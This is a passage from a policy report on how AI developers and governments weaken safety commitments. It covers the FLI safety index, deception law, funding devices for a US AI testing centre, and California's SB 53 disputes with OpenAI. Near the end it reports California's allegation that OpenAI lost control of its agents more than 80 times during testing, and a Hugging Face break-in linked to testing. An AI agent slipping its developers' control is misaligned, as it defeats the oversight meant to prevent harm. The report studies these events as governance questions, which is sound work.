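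### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute designed its *AI Safety Index* (2026) to offset commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure" on developers. In the July edition, which used evidence up to 3 June, the seven reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from commitments to pause.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Grade in July 2026 | Grade in December 2025 |
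|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the two editions, but it kept the same grade and ranked first. Meta's grade rose. The reviewers criticised four companies for retreating, and those companies took the top four places.

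Withdrawing a promise has little effect on the overall grade, because safety frameworks are one of six domains and account for four of the 37 indicators. If the domains count equally and Anthropic lost two full letter grades for its framework, its overall score would fall by about 0.33, which is less than its lead over OpenAI. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much any reviewer penalised Anthropic for the change.

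The ranking can still be fair. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, and a company that publishes a lot and then weakens one promise may be safer than one that never promised anything. But the written findings are a better guide than the grade to whether a company keeps its promises. The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change. In mid-November, the company's latest policy still included it.

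The institute also advocates strong action on AI risk. One of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and another is the same Robert Trager who studied audience costs. Their expertise is relevant, but reviewers who worry less about extreme risks might have graded the companies differently.

Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the method did not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Its complaint about open models is partly fair for indicators that assume a developer controls how customers use its model. It is less convincing for the lack of a published safety framework, since a company can publish one whether or not its models are open. Mistral also argued to Axios that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk. eWeek's *No Major AI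 Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model works in practice.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, citing the fact that more than half of them had answered it. That shows they care somewhat about the result, but participation has not grown recently. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight had answered for an earlier edition.

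### Customers and investors

Anthropic's reported revenue run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to over $30 billion in April. The company dropped its pause commitment in between. If customers penalized it for this, the penalty was too small to stop the run rate from more than doubling.

These figures do not rule out a penalty. Measuring one would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have grown under the old policy. If the change drove away a tenth of the new business, the run rate would have reached about $31.8 billion without it, and nobody outside the company could have noticed the missing $1.8 billion in such rapid growth.

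The timing makes the comparison harder still, because demand for AI coding tools was rising quickly and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that same week. During the dispute, Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. Some customers may have come because Anthropic had kept its limits on military use, which could hide the loss of others who disliked the new safety policy. Better evidence would be a survey of customers who left, or a comparison of cancellations before and after the change among buyers who had asked about safety.

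Anthropic is likely to face only a small penalty for withdrawing a pause commitment, because the commitment mainly protects people who are not its customers, while a pause would deprive its customers of a better model. Investors may even welcome the end of a promise that could have kept a product off the market. In this record, the largest penalty imposed by a customer was the Pentagon's, for Anthropic's refusal to drop a promise.

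### When a broken promise is deception

Breaking a public promise is not in itself illegal in the United States, but it can be if the promise misled customers or investors. AI-specific laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 have separate penalties.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. State laws apply similar standards, and attorneys general and often consumers can enforce them.

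Investors who sue for fraud under federal securities law must show more. They must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to a reasonable investor, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. These rules cover sales of shares in both private and public companies.

| What the developer does | Consumer law | Securities law |
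|---|---|---|
| Promises a safeguard that it does not intend to apply | Deceptive if the promise is material to buyers | Can be fraud if it is material to investors |
| Ends the safeguard but leaves the claim on its website | Probably deceptive to people who buy after that | Can be fraud, especially if the developer repeats the claim while selling shares |
| Announces the change before making it | Usually lawful for new customers | Usually lawful if the earlier statements were true |
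| Applies a weaker policy to people who have already relied on the old one | Can be unfair or deceptive | Usually no claim, unless an earlier statement was misleading |

The FTC brought a case of the last kind in 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children, had promised not to share its customers' personal information. It rented the information out anyway, then changed its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to data it had collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that the company had acted unfairly as well as deceptively. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek much larger penalties if the company later breaks a settlement order.

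A similar case over a frontier safety promise would be harder to win. Gateway's customers had handed over their own data, whereas someone who pays for a chatbot may not have thought about whether terrorists could misuse it. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a developer could try to show that its safety promise made no difference to buyers. An employee who joined because of the promise is not a consumer and would probably have to sue for fraud or breach of contract.

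Vague promises are also difficult to enforce. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's ethics code. The court considered the code aspirational, so publishing it was not a claim that everyone obeyed it. Specific claims carry more legal risk. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors sued Massey Energy over its safety statements, including accident figures they said were false. A court let the case proceed, and it later settled for $265 million.

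Anthropic's change would make a weak deception case, because the company announced it and published the new text. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 might make a stronger one, because xAI's policy still promised not to deploy a model that lied so often, but the company published the failing score and argued that the limit did not cover coding models. OpenAI's 20% promise would raise the question of what OpenAI intended in July 2023, which outsiders can't answer without internal documents.

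*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent audits would make it easier to assign blame after an incident, and that a company could use an audit to show that it had followed good practice.

The FTC has investigated AI developers, but no court appears to have found a frontier developer liable for deception because it dropped a public safety commitment. Existing cases against AI companies mostly concern other claims. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 that year for false claims about using AI. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in 2025 and later alleged that it had weakened ChatGPT's rules on discussing suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Their case concerns a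 withdrawn safeguard, but it rests mainly on claims that the product was dangerous.

### Whether punishment discourages new promises

If critics and courts punish only broken promises, a developer that has promised nothing escapes punishment, and other developers may learn to promise less. Avoiding promises in this way also makes audience costs hard to study.

Some of the lost promises would have been worth little. Suppose a promise brings a developer $60 million in goodwill and has a 50% chance of becoming expensive to keep. The table shows what the developer does if it cares only about money.

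| Cost of keeping the promise, if it becomes expensive | Penalty of $80 million for dropping it | Penalty of $170 million for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Makes the promise and drops it when it becomes expensive | Makes the promise and keeps it |
| $200 million | Makes the promise and drops it when it becomes expensive | Does not make the promise |

With the higher penalty, the developer makes fewer promises but keeps the one it makes. The public loses only a promise that the developer would have dropped under the lower penalty. That is still a loss if the promise would have led to useful work, such as new tests or better security, before the developer dropped it.

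The result changes if developers are also punished for making no promise. If making no promise costs a developer $50 million and dropping one costs $250 million, it will make even the more expensive promise and keep it. It then expects to lose only $40 million, which is a 50% chance of paying $200 million minus the $60 million in goodwill.

Some evidence suggests that developers are promising less. xAI removed its capability thresholds after a model had exceeded them. Anthropic turned some requirements into goals that it can change, and Holden Karnofsky defended this partly by arguing that the old commitments were unrealistic. Neither case shows that fear of punishment was the cause. Competition and technical difficulty would have the same effect, and the penalties so far have been too small to give developers much reason to promise less.

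The July index provides some evidence against the perverse effect, because its reviewers gave low grades to companies that stayed silent. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no full safety framework, and both received an F for that domain and overall. Anthropic received a B- for its framework despite weakening it. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. But some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

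Deception law is more of a problem, because a company is liable for what it says but faces little risk if it says nothing. American privacy law had the same weakness until 2004, when California began requiring commercial websites to post privacy policies. Companies could still limit their risk by writing vague ones. Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but they can still reduce their legal risk by making fewer firm promises in them.

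## How to make a government's commitment harder to withdraw

Governments have so far lost little by dropping their AI promises, so a government that wants a promise to last has to make it harder to drop, rather than count on critics to defend it. Its ability to do this is limited because a legislature can generally repeal whatever an earlier one enacted, as the US Supreme Court restated in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012).

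A parliamentary majority can easily get round a special rule, as one did in Britain in 2019. A 2011 law allowed an early election only if the government lost a confidence vote or two thirds of the House of Commons agreed. Boris Johnson's government repeatedly failed to get two thirds, so it used a simple majority to pass a new law setting an election date.

A legislature can still require more people to agree to a withdrawal and make sure the public hears about it.

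### Should a legislature be able to bind its successors?

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend entrenchment in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They find no good basis for the ban on it in the US Constitution's text, structure or history. They also point out that legislatures already constrain their successors, for example by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay. If that is acceptable, they see no reason to forbid a law that openly requires a larger majority for its own repeal.

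Some policies work only if people expect them to last. An expert might not leave a well-paid job to join a government testing body that the next president could close.

The democratic objection to making laws harder to repeal is that a newly elected government might be unable to do what voters elected it to do. A party that expected to lose could entrench its whole programme in its last weeks in power. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport propose a compromise in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), under which a law could require a two-thirds vote for repeal only if it had passed by two thirds. This would stop a narrow majority from entrenching its laws, but few contested AI laws would pass by that margin.

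The objection is especially strong for technical rules about AI, because a useful test may be useless within three years. It is weaker for a testing body's budget and its duty to publish, which do not depend on any particular test. A legislature can protect both and let the staff choose the methods.

Contracts can make withdrawal expensive. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them by contract, even though Congress was free to change the rules. A testing body could likewise sign multi-year contracts for computing power, so that closing it early would save less money.

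### A founding statute and money for several years

The devices below run roughly from those that take a new law to undo to those that only expose a withdrawal.

A founding statute stops a minister or president from acting alone to abolish a body. If the statute lists the body's duties and location, it also makes the body harder to redefine or transfer. It does not guarantee funding, however. The Office of Technology Assessment has been closed since 1995 for lack of money, although its statute is still in force.

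A statute can also contain its own end date, or sunset. Supporters of sunsets argue that they make legislators check whether a law still works. But with a sunset, a law's defenders have to win a new vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to remove it.

Even a popular law can be hard to renew. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, was written to expire after ten years. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Congress has since extended it only to 11 December 2026. Thirty-five business associations want it to run until 2035, and the House has agreed, but the extension is part of a defence bill that stalled in the Senate. An AI testing centre would have fewer organised defenders, so a law establishing one could be even harder to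 renew.

Multi-year funding protects a body from annual cuts and gaps between budgets until the term ends, though a later law can take the money back sooner. In 2003 Congress gave Project BioShield about $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on buying treatments for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. The term was long because companies needed to know that the government would still be a buyer when they finished developing a drug. Congress later moved more than $1 billion of the money to other purposes, and after the ten years the programme had to compete for annual funding.

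### Fees paid by the industry

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. An application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

Congress could easily have treated this income as a reason to cut the FDA's ordinary funding, so it added a trigger. The FDA must refund the fees unless its ordinary appropriation for salaries and expenses is at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. Suppose an AI testing body under a similar rule received the minimum $20 million from Congress and $64 million in fees. A $1 million cut would cost it $65 million, so a legislator seeking a small saving would have a strong reason to cut something else.

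The same trigger would give a legislator who wanted to close the body an easy way to do it. It also protects only the minimum level of funding. The FDA's ordinary funding has grown well beyond the 1997 level, so Congress could cut it substantially without losing the fees. Congress can also change the condition. It set a similar one for medical device fees in 2002, failed to provide the required money in the first two years, and relaxed the condition in 2005.

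The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses, which weakens one motive for cutting its budget, since a cut would save taxpayers little. In fiscal 2024 it had a budget of about $944 million and planned to recover roughly $800 million in fees. The fees do not guarantee that budget, because Congress still sets it each year and the commission charges only enough to cover the share it is required to recover.

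Fee income also depends on how many companies are left to pay. As reactors closed, the remaining operators faced a larger share of the costs, and Congress capped the annual fee per reactor in a law signed in January 2019. Only a few companies would fund an AI testing body, so one merger or bankruptcy could leave a large gap in its income.

### Does fee funding give industry too much influence?

Companies that pay a regulator may come to expect good service from it. The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with industry over goals, including how quickly it should review applications. Drug companies can therefore press for changes while the FDA needs a new law to keep much of its staff.

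There is some evidence that the deadlines affected safety. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed some of the data. Even if the finding is right, it counts more against negotiated deadlines than against fees, because a legislature can charge a fee without promising a fast decision in return.

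The American AI testing centre charges developers nothing but depends on their voluntary cooperation, so a developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. A centre funded by compulsory fees, with a legal right to test models, would probably be more independent because developers could not stop paying.

Donations would be a worse way to fund core work, because a donor can stop giving after a report it dislikes. The Institute for Progress supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could fund work at NIST. It expects the foundation to pay for extras such as fellowships and Congress to keep funding core work.

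Every developer above a stated size should therefore have to pay a fee to fund an AI testing body, whatever the tests find. A statute should set the formula for the fee, so that the body does not have to negotiate with the companies it tests. The burden would be small. If eight developers shared $64 million equally, each would pay $8 million, less than 0.03% of the $30 billion revenue run rate that Anthropic had reached by April 2026. Smaller developers would need a lower rate.

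### Floors and limits on withholding

A funding floor requires an agency to spend at least a stated amount on one activity, so managers cannot divert that money to something else. The floor must be in the spending law, because floors in authorisations and committee reports do not guarantee money. It must also use the words "not less than". The centre's funding for fiscal 2026 was "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no minimum.

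Most funding floors last only as long as the spending law that sets them. California has a rare entrenched floor, Proposition 98, which voters approved in 1988. It guarantees schools and community colleges a minimum amount each year, and the legislature can suspend it only by a two-thirds vote. Legislators did so in 2004 and 2010, when the state was short of money, so even an entrenched floor can be suspended in the years when a programme most needs it.

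Limits on impoundment restrict a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. The existing American limits are weak because few people can enforce them. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) may sue to release withheld money, but has done so only once, in 1975. In September 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that the law probably prevents aid groups from suing on their own. The House passed a bill in 2021 that would have made agencies release withheld money at least 90 days before it expired, but the Senate did not pass it. Such a deadline would stop a president from withholding money until it expires, if someone could sue when an agency missed the deadline.

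### Duties to explain and independent reports

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 relies heavily on making ministers explain their decisions. Ministers must set five-year limits on emissions, which the Act calls carbon budgets. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body, recommends each limit, and ministers who choose a different one must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and ministers must reply by 15 October.

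This arrangement is good at preventing quiet reversals. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak's government postponed its ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035. The Act did not stop the delay, but within a month the committee published an assessment of its effect on Britain's targets.

Critics can also enforce the duty to report in court. In 2022 campaigners challenged the government's net-zero strategy. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the emissions cuts required for one carbon budget, but the government did not tell Parliament this in the strategy. The High Court found the strategy unlawful and ordered a new one, and in 2024 it found the replacement unlawful too.

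Britain met its first three carbon budgets, but the 2008 recession and the decline of coal helped, so it is hard to tell how much the Climate Change Act contributed. The Act has no protection against repeal, and the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal it.

Governments can also weaken the reporting body. Ministers left the Climate Change Committee with an interim chair for about two years from mid-2023. In the United States, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. A notice rule needs a remedy, such as keeping the official in office until the notice period ends.

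### The bill to protect the American testing centre

The commerce secretary set up the centre, which still has no statute of its own, so a secretary can close it. H.R. 9363, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 18 June 2026, would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 to 0 a week later. In early August, Modern Action, a website that tracks bills, still listed that vote as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it and the president signs it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Committee approval is a weak sign that this will happen. The committee approved a similar bill in September 2024, with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024), but it never became law.

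The next Congress may want a stronger version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, told colleagues she would have supported raising the centre's authorisation from $20 million to $100 million a year. It also reported that a separate draft from Representative Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million, but only for fiscal 2027 to 2029.

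The table shows how the mechanisms of withdrawal apply to the text of the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The committee added three research and standards tasks to that text before approving it.

| Mechanism | What the bill would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | A secretary closing the centre alone | The whole section expires five years after enactment |
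| Transfer | Formally moving the centre out of NIST without a new law | Lending its staff to other offices, or having them report elsewhere |
| Redefinition | Dropping the listed duties, such as assessing American and foreign systems | The centre defines which AI systems its main duties cover, and can narrow the definition |
| Budget starvation | Little: Congress would get a yearly report on the centre's budget and staff shortages | Congress could provide less than $20 million, or nothing |
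| Quiet reversal | Nothing: the director "may" publish evaluations | The centre could stop publishing without giving a reason |
| Postponement | An open-ended start: the secretary has 60 days to establish the centre and three months to appoint a director | No deadline for replacing a director who leaves |
| Decay | Some: the director must track trends in AI | No duty to replace outdated tests |
| Added condition | Nothing | Congress could attach a rider to the centre's money |

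Two of these gaps already matter. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun to supervise the centre's staff informally. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

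A White House official defended the move by citing problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. Closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money, but they could also discourage it from reporting something embarrassing about an American developer. H.R. 9363 would not clearly forbid the centre from withholding such findings or from having an informal reporting line.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lost a publication requirement in committee. The 16 June draft would have required the centre to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices it supported. The 22 June substitute dropped this requirement, although the committee's summary describes the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes". Both versions made publishing test results optional. The centre would also need a company's consent to publish information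 the company had given it.

Security and trade secrets are reasons to remove details from a test report, but they do not justify withholding the fact that the test took place or its general result. A detailed report could teach an attacker how to misuse a model, and companies might refuse voluntary tests if they could not protect trade secrets.

The bill also authorises a fixed $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. With 2.5% annual inflation, the final year's $20 million would buy what $17.7 million buys in fiscal 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher figure but did not want the authorisation to endanger the bill's progress.

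### Clauses to add

The first clause below belongs in the annual spending law, and the others could go into H.R. 9363 or its successor.

1. **Floor.** "Of the money for NIST's research, not less than $27 million is for the Center. It remains available for three years."
2. **Shortfall.** "If Congress provides less than the Center's duties cost, the Secretary must publish, within 60 days, a list of the duties that the Center will not carry out in full."
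3. **Publication.** "The Director must publish the result of every evaluation within 90 days of finishing it. The Director may remove details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but must say what kind of material is missing. No company may veto the general result."
4. **Independence.** "Only the Director decides what an evaluation concludes. If anyone outside the Center asks for a change to a conclusion, the Director must report the request to Congress within 30 days."
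5. **Leadership.** "The Director serves for five years. A removal takes effect 30 days after the President or Secretary sends Congress written reasons. The Secretary must fill a vacancy within 120 days."
6. **Scope.** "The Center may narrow its definition of covered systems only after publishing its reasons and waiting 60 days."
7. **Outside review.** "Each year the GAO compares the Center's duties with its money, staff and publications, and recommends changes. The Secretary must answer each recommendation publicly within 90 days."
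8. **No sunset.** "This section remains in force until Congress repeals it. Congress will review it every five years."

The $27 million floor matches the administration's own request for fiscal 2027 and would roughly cover the limited version of the centre that the Institute for Progress priced. Congress already uses this kind of wording. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill of November 2026 gives the International Trade Administration $590 million, of which $102 million remains available until September 2028. The bill sets aside "not less than" $16.4 million for enforcing duties on unfairly priced Chinese imports and lets the agency keep $12 million in fees.

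A government should not introduce an industry fee until testing is compulsory. If only companies that volunteered for tests had to pay, the fee would discourage them from volunteering. Charging every large developer would avoid this, but companies would reasonably object to paying for a centre that had no power to test their competitors.

While testing is voluntary, the publication clause could also discourage companies from taking part, because one that expects a bad result can refuse. The Director should therefore also publish which developers agreed to tests and which declined, although some would still decline.

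Sponsors who cannot get all eight clauses should prioritise the duty to publish and the removal of the sunset. Neither requires much new money, so Babin's worry about the authorisation does not apply. Without a duty to publish, outsiders may not notice that the centre has stopped working until a former employee talks to a reporter.

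## How to make a developer's commitment harder to withdraw

A developer's managers and board can rewrite a voluntary safety policy on their own. Making that harder requires giving someone outside the company the power to object, or ensuring that the developer loses something when it withdraws a commitment. California's Senate Bill 53 gives the state's attorney general some power to object.

### What California requires

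California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

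A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation of the law, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

This makes many quiet reversals illegal, because a developer can no longer delete an important duty without publishing a reason. But the law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is important enough to announce.

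The law also helps outsiders find breaches. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. About every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, but the public cannot see that summary.

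The main gap is that the law lets a developer weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. Suppose a framework requires outside experts to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and the experts need another two months. The developer deletes the requirement on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March, and publishes the new text with its reasons on 31 March, within the 30-day deadline. The attorney general could argue that the old version still applied on 2 March because it was still on the website, and the law does not settle this. A developer can avoid the argument by publishing the weaker text first and releasing the model a day later.

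The published reason has to be honest, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The law does not require a good reason, so "Our competitors do not do this" would be enough.

California's legislators considered stronger terms than those in the final law. An analysis for a State Assembly committee describes a version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law does not require them. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

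SB 53 also has two exceptions that no developer controls. It does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that such a contract could conflict with a safeguard.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the promised safeguards against misaligned behaviour. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI repeated its explanation from the model's safety report that it had to provide those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

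OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for long enough, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored higher than any other model on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

That second argument matters for every developer under SB 53. If OpenAI's explanation only restated what the framework already meant, the company did not have to notify the public. If the explanation narrowed the promise, it may have been a material modification, which OpenAI would have had to publish and justify as such. A developer that can "clarify" its framework on the day of a release has little need to amend it. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that the law was unclear about what counts as a violation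 of a developer's own framework.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In May 2026 OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's SB 53 and kept the older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The safeguards disputed in February came from the older document. If OpenAI skipped them today, it could argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy. The attorney general could answer that SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, not by what a company calls it, and that OpenAI describes the two documents as working together.

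The new document soon led to a second complaint. The document sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but without tiers so far. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied.

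OpenAI's wording gives it some defence, because it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But it also wrote that it estimates the severity and probability of loss of control. If it made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary with the release. If it did not, it would have to explain how it had followed its framework. The second complaint therefore looks stronger than the first, which depended on how to read one sentence.

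California has since sued OpenAI over a different matter, the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53.

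*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. One likely reason is that it happened during testing. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation.

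The case still involves alleged broken promises. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

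Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he challenges. An order to change its practices would be harder for OpenAI to withdraw from than any commitment in a framework, because OpenAI would need the court's permission to change the order. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke SB 53.

### Does the law set a floor?

A law can stop a developer from weakening its framework too far only if the law sets a minimum the framework must meet. The table shows whether each of four sets of rules includes such a minimum.

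| Rules | What a developer must do | Is there a floor? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics | On topics only: the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting of incidents | On topics only |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Have annual independent audits from 2028 | Not through the audits, if the auditor only checks the company against its own framework |
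| The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, whatever the framework contains | Yes, but in general terms |

California requires a developer to describe its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and the use of outside assessors. The developer therefore can't drop a topic altogether, but it could replace "outside experts test every model" with "we consult outside experts when we think it useful", since both describe an approach.

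The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have set a minimum safety standard by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

Annual audits would make it harder for a developer to hide a breach, which matters because so much depends on tests that only the company sees. But an audit that checks only whether the developer follows its current framework would miss any duty deleted earlier in the year. The auditor should therefore also compare the framework with the previous year's version and report everything the company removed.

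In the EU, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is in the AI Act, so a developer can't remove it by editing its own policy. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories must consider four named risks, the same four that OpenAI lists in its Frontier Governance Framework, and define in advance what level of risk they will accept. The developer proposes that level, but the European Commission can challenge it and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

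The EU has the strongest of the four arrangements because it separates the legal duty from the company's account of how it meets that duty. Its weakness is that words like "acceptable" leave a lot to the regulator's judgement and willingness to enforce the duty.

Legislators could base a more precise minimum standard on what developers already promise. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on each of their criteria would score 54%, three times the median. A company could not easily call any one of those practices impossible when a competitor has already promised it, but nobody has yet shown that one company can do them all.

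### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary promises before OpenAI did. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It wants the voluntary policy to be able to go beyond the law or differ from it.

The separation makes sense because missing an ambitious goal in the legal framework could lead to a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers would advise it to aim lower or write more vaguely. A voluntary document also lets a company cover risks that fall outside a law's definitions. OpenAI gives a similar reason, noting that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently than the law does and does not depend on how much computing power was used for training.

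A developer with both a voluntary policy and a compliance framework can put its strictest promises in the voluntary policy, where they have the least legal protection. Anthropic's pause commitment was in its voluntary policy, so dropping the commitment in February 2026 did not by itself change what the company owed under its compliance framework.

SB 53 gives a developer's voluntary policy some legal force, because it bans misleading statements in anything the developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban covers a promise that the developer has secretly stopped keeping, but it doesn't stop the developer from announcing that it will no longer keep the promise.

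A developer that wants people to believe its promises could move individual ones into the legal document, which the attorney general can enforce. For example, it could move its promise of outside testing there and keep uncertain research goals in the voluntary policy. People could then ask, about any promise left in the voluntary policy, why the company did not want the attorney general to enforce it.

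### Charters, trusts and outside approval

A company can also restrain itself without a new law, for example by putting a promise in its charter, which managers cannot change alone. Charters suit broad purposes and powers better than technical thresholds, which need frequent revision.

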